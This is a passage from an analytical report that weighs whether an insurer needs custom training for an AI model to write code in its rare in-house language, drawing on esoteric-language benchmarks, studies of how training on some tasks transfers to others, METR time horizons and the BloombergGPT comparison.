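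Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Allowing eight attempts at each Befunge-98 problem helped little more, raising the score of the same developer's model from 5.0% to 8.8%.

Examples in the prompt can help more when a language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested four other obscure languages, including Pyth, where examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra attribute this gain to Pyth's similarity to Python. The insurer's language is probably more like Pyth than Befunge-98 in this respect, because people who design a language for colleagues tend to borrow from languages they already know.

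### What changed when models could run code

The first *EsoLang-Bench* results, in March 2026, already included a test of agents with tools. According to the project page, these agents scored about twice as high as models working from a prompt alone, with OpenAI's Codex reaching 13.8% on Brainfuck. Even these scores seemed to show a hard limit on what the models could do.

By June, the best agents could solve most of these problems. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems for a language in one session. It could keep files, run code without limit, and submit up to three answers per problem to hidden tests. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting,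 averaged 99.7% across the four languages. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 66.3%, and the other three agents scored between 11.3% and 32.5%.

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two best agents mostly wrote Python programs that output code in the target language, instead of writing that code by hand. The prompt hadn't suggested this technique, which is called metaprogramming. On one Brainfuck problem, adding two integers, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck that passed every test. With a generator, the agent can name things like "the cell that holds the minus sign" instead of having to remember where everything is on the tape.

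When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Opus's fell from 64 to 27. The generators didn't have to be in Python, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust, which are also mainstream languages.

They then tried to pass the technique on to weaker agents. Given a written description of the strategy, Sonnet still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems, but it solved 64 with a small library of helper code that contained no solutions to the test problems. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the description and to 53 with the library. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved no more than 7 with either. So Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini seem to have lacked the ability to write the helper code more than the idea of writing it, while Haiku couldn't make much use of code that somebody else had written. Similarly,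 allowing more runs of the interpreter clearly helped Opus but barely helped Haiku.

It is hard to say how much of the rise came from better models and how much from the better set-up. The current version of *EsoLang-Bench* also attributes its best scores to GPT-5.4. If so, the same model went from about 5% to 99.7% on these four languages. But the benchmark's first version listed the same scores under GPT-5.2, so the earlier results may have come from an older model.

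No one outside the developers knows what the best agents practised on. Training on the benchmark is unlikely, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and the first version of the paper is dated 10 March. But the problems are standard, and people have posted plenty of Brainfuck online. Post-training could well have included practice at writing code generators in Python, which would count as domain training at most, unless the generators produced one of these languages. Sharma and colleagues say they can't rule out exposure to the languages.

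### Rarity or plain difficulty

The low scores in March fit the premise that thin training data causes failure, but difficulty explains them equally well, because these languages are deliberately hard to use as well as rare. If rarity were the main cause, scores should fall as the languages get rarer. The table lists the languages from most to least common on GitHub. The last two columns cover the agents in the June test.

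| Language | Tagged repositories | Best score, March 2026 | Average of six agents, June 2026 | Best agent, June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 35% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 48% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 48% | 100% |

(The March column leaves out the separate test of agents with tools.)

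Brainfuck is by far the most common of the five languages, but it was the hardest of the four in June. Whitespace went from the bottom of the table to the top. Its characters are invisible, but an agent can have a script write them, and the language otherwise resembles assembly, in which a program is a list of basic instructions with jumps to labelled places. How awkward a language is to write seems to predict these scores better than how rare it is, though four or five languages are too few for a firm conclusion and GitHub tags are a crude measure of how much a model has read.

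Sharma and Chopra favour rarity as the explanation, with some evidence. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% of GPT-5.4's failed programs had syntax errors, and 35–60% ran but gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70–100% of attempts failed before they could run. Models writing Whitespace kept adding visible characters even when explicitly told not to, which seems to show that they had hardly ever seen a complete Whitespace program. But Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace, so even this difference between the languages doesn't follow the repository counts.

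Sharma and Chopra also argue that difficulty alone can't produce such low scores, because models have solved Olympiad mathematics and even some open research problems. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a hard proof and a 24,500-character Brainfuck program are difficult in different ways, and a person who is good at the first might be hopeless at the second. Banning generators didn't change how rare Brainfuck was in training, but it removed well over half of the solutions, which suggests that the difficulty of writing such programs matters. Sharma and Chopra accept that they haven't proved that rarity is the cause. They suggest inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model sees in training while keeping its complexity the same.

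*CFLBENCH*, by Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues, goes part of the way toward separating rarity from difficulty. It uses 19 small invented languages that share a vocabulary but differ in how a program moves from one instruction to the next, and a model has to learn each one from a few examples and from running code. All 19 were new, so differences in score between them can't come from how often a model met them in training. A test of this kind would be a better guide to the insurer's prospects than Brainfuck is, because the insurer's language is extremely rare but, one hopes, not hard, a combination that none of the five esoteric languages has.

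*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Escape Unfamiliar Languages* (2026) summarises work by Acher and Jézéquel, who asked Claude and Codex to build chess engines in 17 languages. The agents produced working engines in all of them, including LaTeX, a system for typesetting documents, but only the engines in mainstream compiled languages played strongly. This may be partly because compiled languages run fast, which matters a lot in chess but wouldn't matter when the insurer processes a claim. A language's rarity apparently didn't stop the agents from building a working engine, though it may have affected the engine's quality.

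### Which parts of the insurer's task are rare

A model can assemble many skills from others it already has. Long division, for instance, is mostly multiplication and subtraction in a fixed order, so a model that had never seen it but could reliably multiply and subtract might manage it from a description. Facts such as the capital of Burkina Faso are different because a model can't work them out from similar facts, such as the capitals of other countries.

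A model may be able to assemble a skill but not do so reliably. Suppose that translating one of the insurer's requests takes ten steps, such as finding the relevant dates, choosing the right condition and nesting an exception correctly. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time and errors are independent, it completes all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), which is close to the insurer's 6 passes in 50. At 98% per step, it completes all ten about 82% of the time. A general improvement in common skills could therefore raise a very low score on a rare task to a fairly good one, without any training on that task. Real errors aren't independent, and a model with tools can catch some of them, but the calculation shows that a low score on a rare task may have nothing to do with the task's rarity.

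The insurer's keywords, policy codes and in-house conventions are facts that never appear in training data, but they can go into the prompt. Reading a request, comparing dates, nesting conditions and fixing errors are skills that come up constantly in ordinary programming. The only other skill the task requires is learning a new language from documentation and using it consistently, which is less common but isn't specific to this insurer.

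The premise would be more convincing if, for example, the insurer's language ran all its rules at once and applied the strictest one, whereas most languages run from top to bottom. A model would then have to override patterns learned from nearly all its training data on programming, and a manual might not be enough. The insurer could check by sorting the failed requests by whether they depend on that feature. If nearly all of them do, training on this language, or on others that work the same way, would begin to seem worthwhile.

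Even then, the Brainfuck results suggest that the insurer could first try a cheaper approach, in which the model writes its rules in Python and a small translator turns them into the in-house language. The model would need to be able to run the result and see the errors. A strong model might build the translator itself. For a weaker one, Sonnet's jump from 12 to 64 problems suggests that a member of staff should write the core of the translator, and that a page of advice would not work as well. Writing it would not require sending any past cases to a developer for training.

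## How far training on some tasks improves others

The agents that solved Brainfuck problems by writing Python used a skill from one language to work in another, but their success doesn't show how much training on some tasks usually improves others. Researchers have measured this in controlled experiments, mostly with small open models, and the results range from nearly full benefit to clear harm.

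A transfer ratio makes the results easier to compare. Suppose that training a model on other tasks raises its score on some task by 4 points, while training it on the task itself raises the score by 20. The transfer ratio is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. In general:

transfer ratio = gain on the task from training on other tasks ÷ gain on the task from training on the task itself

A ratio of 1 means the other training works as well as practice on the task. A ratio of 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative ratio means it lowers the score. If training on the insurer's 300 cases would raise a model from 6 passes to 45, other training with a ratio of 0.1 would raise it to about 10, and other training with a ratio of 0.5 would raise it to about 25.

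The ratio depends on the model and both training sets. If the training on the task itself is poor, the denominator is small and the ratio is misleadingly large. Ratios from several training sets can't simply be added, because two sets may teach the same skill.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train two open models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each training run used one of five text environments, and the researchers then tested the model in all five:

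- WebShop is a simulated online shop.
- SearchQA asks questions that the model answers with a search engine.
- TextCraft is about crafting items, as in the game Minecraft.
- ALFWorld sets household chores.
- BabyAI has the model move around a grid.

The larger model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points in the others, a ratio of about 0.08. The smaller model's ratio was about 0.07. But the changes varied widely between environments. The table shows the change in the larger model's score in each environment, in percentage points.

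| Test environment | Score before training | Gain from training there | Average gain from training in one of the other four | Transfer ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 0.49 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 47.3 | 4.2 | 0.09 |
| WebShop | 28.6 | 57.9 | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 14.9 | −0.1 | 0.00 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 65.4 | −1.4 | −0.02 |

Xi and colleagues suggest that performance on BabyAI and TextCraft improves more because these tasks require little background knowledge. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so a model new to it gets no hint about what went wrong.

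The WebShop average combines a large gain with a large loss. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, a ratio of about 0.32. The model had tended to paste the shopper's entire request into the search box, but after this training it searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and the model apparently came to depend on the list.

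Transfer was much better within a single environment. When the larger model was trained only on an environment's easier tasks, it improved on the harder tasks by 64–94% as much as when it was trained on the harder tasks themselves. Practice in the same environment is close to practice on the task itself, so this result doesn't count against the premise that other training won't help. It suggests, though, that unfamiliar commands and feedback were a bigger obstacle to transfer than harder problems.

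Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got worse results from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, which simulates a laboratory. In one set of runs, training in each environment raised the model's score there by 36 points on average, but lowered its score in every one of the other three. The average loss was 4.4 points, for a ratio of about −0.12. (For training on ALFWorld and testing on WebShop, the paper gives 30.5% in one place and 17.8% in another, but both are below the starting score of 38.3%.)

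Part of this loss is probably forgetting, since Liu and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model on examples from three of the four environments before these runs. In another set of runs, they first trained the model briefly on WebShop, and later training on ALFWorld or Sokoban cut its WebShop score from 34.4% to about 15%. A developer can often avoid such losses. When Xi and colleagues trained their larger model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, it scored 86.3% on WebShop and 82.5% on TextCraft, about as well as models trained on only one of them.

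### Between mathematics, code and other fields

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests of mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. These averages are shaky, and some of the training may have been poor, because eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own fields and three lost more than 20 points outside them.

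The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from a single field in their own experiments. When that field was mathematics, the model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 in other fields. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other fields. These figures don't give a transfer ratio, which requires two gains on the same task.

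Mathematics training helped with code, but neither mathematics nor code training helped with the knowledge-heavy tests. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that mathematics and code follow strict logical steps, while legal or medical questions call for interpretation. Training on knowledge-heavy problems improved mathematics but lowered scores on the knowledge-heavy tests themselves.

The 18 existing models also show how a transfer ratio can mislead. On code, the models trained only on mathematics gained 4.8 points and those trained only on code gained 9.5, so the ratio for mathematics training is about 0.5. On mathematics, the models trained on code gained 15.4 points and those trained on mathematics gained 2.2, so the ratio for code training is 7. That ratio is more likely so high because the two groups started from different models, some with much more room to improve, than because training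 on code improves mathematics seven times as much as training on mathematics does.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, controlled for this by starting from the same model each time. They built a collection of problems called Guru, took 3,000 from each of six fields, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on one field at a time. Mathematics, code and science improved readily after training on other fields. Three fields improved meaningfully only after training on their own problems:

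- logic, which included grid puzzles
- simulation, in which a model predicts what a program will output, or works out its input, without running it
- questions about tables

The logic test Zebra Puzzle is an extreme example. The model must use a list of clues to work out something like who lives where. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru, which includes such puzzles, scored 39.4%. Three models of the same size that other teams had trained on mathematics or science scored 1% or less.

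Cheng and colleagues think that mathematics, code and science benefit because pretraining covers them heavily, so training on almost any reasoning problem brings out knowledge the model already has. This explanation supports the argument about the insurer, because it means transfer is weakest where pretraining data is thin. But the results again don't separate difficulty from rarity. Even within mathematics and code, training on other tasks helped less on hard tests than on easy ones, and the tests with the lowest starting scores hardly improved.

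The researchers also trained a model on all 18,000 problems together. It did about as well in each field as a model trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. The mixture included problems from every field tested, so the result shows that a developer can add fields without much interference, but not that the mixture would help with a seventh field.

### Transfer that matched training on the task

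Some researchers have designed training tasks specifically to improve performance on other tasks. In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that about 70% of coding agents' actions were reasoning, exploring a repository (a project's collection of code files) and writing code. They made four simpler tasks for practising these activities. In one, the agent finds a function from a short description and adds a comment to it. The others are finding the code responsible for a reported bug, finding everything that a function calls, and rewriting a function whose contents are missing.

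The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models on 4,470 successful attempts at these tasks by stronger models. Although this training included no practice at fixing bugs, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.0% to 32.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a flawed but useful test of fixing reported bugs in real projects. The model also improved from 9.0% to 16.9% at writing tests for existing code and from 8.3% to 13.5% at building software libraries.

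The transfer ratio for bug-fixing depends on which training set counts as training on bug-fixing itself. The table compares the 25.4-point gain with the gains from four training sets that include bug-fixing.

| Training set that includes bug-fixing | Examples | Gain in points | Transfer ratio for the simpler tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 13.6 | 1.87 |
| SWE-Play | 704 | 24.2 | 1.05 |
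| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 27.4 | 0.93 |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 33.2 | 0.77 |

The comparison with SWE-smith is probably the fairest because the two sets are similar in size. A ratio of 0.77 is still roughly ten times the average that Xi and colleagues found between their environments. In a smaller comparison with the 7-billion-parameter model, training on 500 examples of finding functions raised the bug-fixing score by 11.0 points, compared with 8.8 points from 491 examples of fixing bugs.

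Training a model on one kind of programming can also make it worse at another, even in the same language. The larger model's score for writing tests fell from 9.0% to 2.8% after it was trained on SWE-Gym's bug-fixing examples.

The strong results also come partly from fixing a basic weakness. The larger model got stuck repeating an action in about 29% of its attempts before training and about 2% after. Leading models presumably get stuck less often, so similar training might help them less.

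In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters. They work at Surge AI, which sells training environments, and built a simulated customer-support department for a fictional seller of computer parts. It has more than 2,500 records, such as orders and warranty policies, and 23 tools for looking up and changing them. After one pass over 1,000 tasks, the model's pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

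The model also improved on tests from outside the company:

| Test | What it involves | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BFCL Simple | Calling one software function correctly | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel | Calling several functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 108 long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

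The retail result is transfer from one customer-service job to another, so it counts as domain training. Toolathlon is better evidence of wider transfer, because its tasks include grading coursework and managing servers. The share of Toolathlon tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%, and the model took more steps per task. Mehta and colleagues think the model learned general working habits, such as checking conditions and doing things in the right order.

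The researchers didn't train a model on Toolathlon's own tasks, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated from these results. They also didn't train a comparison model in a simpler or less realistic environment, so the habits may have come from practice with tools of any kind. Still, training in one customer-support environment clearly improved a large model's work in unrelated applications, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the premise.

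### What made training tasks transfer

Xie and colleagues changed one feature of their coding tasks at a time, so their evidence on this question is unusually direct. Training lost most of its benefit for fixing bugs when the agent only had to describe its plan in a message instead of writing it into a file. Although both involve programming, training on self-contained puzzles helped little with bugs in large projects. This was true even when the researchers put each puzzle inside a dummy repository, because the agent never had to look for the right file.

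Training on more demanding tasks improved performance on other tasks more. Finding a function helped more than writing documentation, which helped more than renaming something. With the same number of examples, training on long attempts also helped more than training on short ones.

With 500 examples, taking one from each of 500 repositories also worked better than taking all of them from 7. Training on the same 12 repositories that the test used gave no advantage, so knowing a particular codebase seems to have mattered less than general skill at finding things in one. This is less reassuring for the insurer than it would be if those repositories were private, because the model may already have learned a lot about these public projects in pretraining.

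Liu and colleagues found that, of their four environments, SciWorld and Sokoban did the least damage to scores on other tasks. Both require long plans and show the model a fair amount of information at each step. Realism didn't seem to matter, since Sokoban's abstract puzzles preserved other abilities better than ALFWorld's household chores. Mehta and colleagues believe realism contributed to their results, but they didn't test this separately, and Liu and colleagues' four environments are too few to settle the question.

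Liu and colleagues tested the effect of extra information by adding irrelevant details to the model's inputs during training. In a household task, the text might mention a monitor showing a shopping page. Scores in the other environments were 6–43% higher, in relative terms, than after training without these details. Most were still lower than before any training, so the added details mainly reduced the losses that training caused.

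Training a model on harder problems can worsen its performance on other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the 7-billion-parameter model gained another 5.9 points on a difficult mathematics competition but scored 9.2 points lower on an easy coding test.

These results suggest that practice in many small invented languages, with manuals and code that has to run, would help a model with the insurer's task, because the practice would share the task's format and most of its steps. Training on a thousand requests in one other company's language would probably help less, and training on general questions about insurance would probably help even less.

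### Mechanize's argument from variety

Each of these experiments may use too few environments for general ability to appear. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), an essay from Mechanize, compares reinforcement learning to pretraining, as Amodei did. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually fine-tuned a model separately for each task. GPT-3 had trained on so much varied text that it could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Mechanize thinks reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, with models practicing too much in too few environments.

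In its essay, Mechanize predicts a shift to "massive-scale training across thousands of diverse environments" and expects the resulting models to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. The company also points to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power than GPT-3 but could only play Go, and Mechanize attributes the difference in what they could do mainly to the training data.

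Developers can collect existing text, but somebody has to build reinforcement learning environments. Mechanize therefore proposes "replication training", in which models practise reproducing existing software and automatic tests check the copy. It also argues that developers could raise spending on reinforcement learning to the level of pretraining without greatly increasing their total costs. Mechanize's business is building environments, so it would profit if developers accepted this argument.

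Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in partial support. He wrote that models trained on a wide range of checkable tasks develop, on their own, strategies that look like reasoning. Strategies such as breaking a problem into parts help with almost any task, so varied training could plausibly produce general ability this way.

In experiments by Xi and colleagues, training on one task sometimes improved performance on another. Training their larger model on WebShop alone raised its TextCraft score by 7.1 points, while training on WebShop and then one other environment raised it by 10.1 to 15.6 points. But adding an environment could also lower a score. A model trained on TextCraft scored 38.3% on WebShop, but only 23.0% after further training on BabyAI. Order mattered too, since training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse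 order.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) come closer in *TRON* to the scale that Mechanize has in mind. They wrote 520 environments, small programs that generate visual puzzles such as reading charts, rotating cubes and finding angles, and trained three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on them. All three improved on every outside test of visual reasoning, by an average of 2.5 to 3.1 points. The consistency is impressive after the mixed results from single environments, but the gains are small for so many environments. The tests covered the same broad abilities as the puzzles, so they don't show whether a model would improve at something unrelated.

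Counting environments may be the wrong way to measure variety, since five hundred puzzles that all reward the same trick are less varied than fifty different jobs. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Echoverse* that software can now generate environments in bulk, so progress is now limited by what each one contains. They find that depth matters, and that an environment is more useful when it targets something the agent gets wrong. If this is right, developers would have to keep finding out where models fail, which is closer to piecemeal work than Mechanize's comparison with GPT-3 suggests.

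The comparison has another weakness. GPT-3 was trained on text that people wrote for their own purposes, so it touched on almost everything they do. Developers choose environments partly because a program can grade the results, so even thousands of environments could leave out work that depends on judgement, such as the biologist's decision about a macrophage. The insurer's work is less likely to be left out, because a program can test whether its code gives the right answer.

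### From small models to the largest

The lowest transfer ratios come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters trained in one environment at a time. Leading developers work on a larger scale. According to Barber and Denain, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Whether the small experiments apply at that scale depends on which difference matters most, such as model size or the number of environments.

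Model size alone doesn't seem to improve transfer much, at least among small models. The ratio that Xi and colleagues found barely changed between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues saw much the same pattern at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion. When Hu and colleagues compared models from the same family, the larger ones gained more in the fields they had trained on but did not transfer better. GLM 4.6 is more than ten times larger than any of these models. Its wider transfer may be due to its size, but it could equally be due to the training environment.

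Longer training in a narrow field is unlikely to improve results in other fields. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere grew during training, then levelled off after about one pass through the data. The poor results are therefore more likely due to the small number of environments than to brief training. The number of environments is also the condition that differs most from how leading developers train.

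Results from the leading developers are hard to interpret. If Kourabi and Patel are right that one pretrained model underlies everything from o1 to the GPT-5 series, the broad improvement between those models came largely from later training. But outsiders don't know which tasks OpenAI used in that training. It may have trained separately on each field that improved, which would be domain training on a very large scale, not transfer.

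These experiments mostly test how well a model performs in a new environment straight after training elsewhere, with nothing like the insurer's manual and past cases to learn from. The insurer needs to know how well a model would perform with those materials. Mechanize's prediction is also about adapting quickly to new tasks. A model's transfer ratio could be near zero without the manual and high with it.

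A better experiment would train copies of the same large model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, using the same amount of computing for each. It would then test every copy on an invented language, with its manual provided, and compare the results with those of a copy trained on that language. If the ratio rose steadily with the number of environments, Mechanize's argument would look strong. If it stayed near 0.1, the insurer would have a much better reason to think that its own files were necessary.

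Until someone publishes such a result, the premise is most plausible when the other training is narrow and shares few steps with the task. It is much less plausible when the other training practises the same steps in many settings, as the simpler coding tasks did. The insurer's task consists mostly of such common steps, so a ratio of 0.08 is probably too pessimistic for it.

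## What later general models did with tasks that earlier ones failed

Most controlled experiments on transfer use small models. The record of released models also covers the largest ones, and it includes many tasks that one model failed and a later one passed. But developers seldom disclose what they trained on, so it is often unclear why the later model succeeded.

### Different levels, similar growth

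METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes, on its own, about half of the tasks that take a human professional an hour. It completes a larger share of ten-minute tasks and a smaller share of all-day tasks.

METR first applied the measure to software and research tasks, on which horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) got the same figure, 196 days, after revising the tasks, though it kept its old estimates for the earliest models. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) estimated horizons in other fields from the published scores on nine existing tests.

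On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

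Closing a fifty-fold gap takes fewer than six doublings, because 2^5.6 is about 50. At four months per doubling, that is just under two years, which fits METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind the leading fields. At Tesla's rate, it would take more than nine years. A single failed test shows only how good models are now, so a company that wants to know when a failure will end also needs to know how fast models are improving at the task.

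AI can also master similar-looking tasks many years apart. METR points out that programmers built a superhuman chess engine in 1997, but nobody built one for Go until 2016.

Some of the data behind these horizons is rough. For example, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how long mathematics problems take by timing himself on 28 of them. Selection bias is a bigger problem here. Tests are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models on similar problems, and people may tend to write tests for fields where they expect progress soon. The nine tests include almost nothing from management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

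METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its human times are closer to those of a new hire or a remote contractor than to those of someone who knows the organisation well. For a private task, an outsider's time is therefore the one to compare with a model's horizon. The insurer's claims specialist might write in twenty minutes what would take an outside programmer most of a day with the manual.

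### Thousands of workplace tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied much more ordinary work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They wrote 12,078 examples covering 6,648 of these tasks and gave each example to five of the 41 models in the study. People with experience of the job gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

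Across all the models, 60% of answers met that standard, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates grew by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, depending on task length.

Newer models also improved by similar amounts in nearly all of the 22 job families into which the researchers sorted the tasks. Average success rates in these families ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. Developers are very unlikely to have built separate training for each of the 6,648 tasks, so most of this improvement must have come from something less specific.

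The study is limited evidence about niche tasks for two reasons. The researchers put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of at most 700 words, which excluded any work that involves opening files or using software. The insurer can at least supply its manual in the prompt too. The more serious limit is that the tasks come from a public catalogue of common occupations, and general training data contains plenty of writing about most of them. The results therefore show that models improved across a wide range of familiar work, but not that they improved at unfamiliar work.

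Mertens and colleagues project that leading models will complete most of these tasks to an acceptable standard 88–97% of the time by 2030. They describe this as an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, they estimated that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months. In the July version, they changed this to 2.7 months, but their estimate of the yearly gain in success barely changed from March's 8–11 percentage points. The yearly gain is the more reliable measure because task length has so little effect on success in this data that a small rise in the success rate corresponds to a huge change in length.

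### Why a failure can end suddenly

As with the insurer's ten-step requests, a small gain on each step can become a large gain on the whole task, and the change is more abrupt when there are more steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A later model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time, even though nobody would notice the four-point gain per step in ordinary use.

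| Success at each step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 1% | about 0% |
| 90% | 12% | about 0% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

The last column shows how a task can look hopeless for years. While models' success rate per step rises from 80% to 95%, they still fail a 100-step task almost every time, and a company testing them on it could reasonably conclude that they aren't getting better at it. At 99% per step, they pass more than a third of the time.

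The calculation doesn't apply if a model always gets one particular step wrong, because it then always fails the task, however good it becomes at the other nineteen. Something like this happened with OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. According to Epoch AI, people completed about 73% of the tasks, taking a median of under two minutes, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. In a sample of failures from the original OSWorld experiments, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the work correctly.

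Not every long task requires many steps. METR found that the length of a video hardly affected whether models could answer questions about it, presumably because a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. In Mertens and colleagues' data, a task that took ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 points lower. They think the most likely reason for the difference from METR's software tasks is that tasks such as finding a subtle bug have one right answer, whereas workplace writing can be acceptable in many forms.

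This difference has a large effect on forecasts. In the workplace data, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew by very roughly half each year. If the insurer's task followed that pattern, 6 passes would become about 12 after two years. The odds rise faster on the average curve that METR fitted to its software tasks, multiplying by about 1.8 each time the horizon doubles. On that curve, 6 passes would become about 26 after two years if the horizon doubled every seven months, or about 42 if it doubled every four months.

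The insurer's task looks more like METR's, since a single wrong condition makes the code fail. But these figures are based on the assumption that models improve at the insurer's task as fast as they do at the average software task, and someone who thinks it needs special training would deny that. A more direct test of that belief is to look at cases where a developer did provide special training and a more general model came out later.

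### Bloomberg's finance model

In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) described a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg had trained for finance. They assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text, such as news and company filings, and added 345 billion tokens of general text. They argued that general models could not replace specialised ones, and reported that theirs beat existing models on financial tests by wide margins.

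OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared the two on public tests in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* They also included models that researchers had trained for each test, most of them far smaller, so readers can distinguish the effect of domain training from that of task-specific training. The table gives GPT-4's result with the best prompt they tried. Scores run from 0 to 100, but the measure varies between tests.

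| Test | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained for the test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tone of sentences in financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Tone toward a particular company or topic | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Tone of tweets about shares | 72.1 | not tested | 72.0 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Relations between names in company filings | 46.9 | not tested | 56.3 |
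| Calculations from financial reports | 78.0 | not tested | 68.9 |
| Calculations over several questions | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT in four of five comparisons, including the last test, where it led by 33 points. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may be the reason. If so, a specialised model trained at a modest scale can lose to a larger general one even in its own field.

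BloombergGPT is a poor test of what private data can do, though, because it was trained much more on finance in general than on anything specific to Bloomberg. About 298 billion of its 363 billion financial tokens came from web pages. Documents written by Bloomberg made up 5 billion, or 0.7% of all the model's training data.

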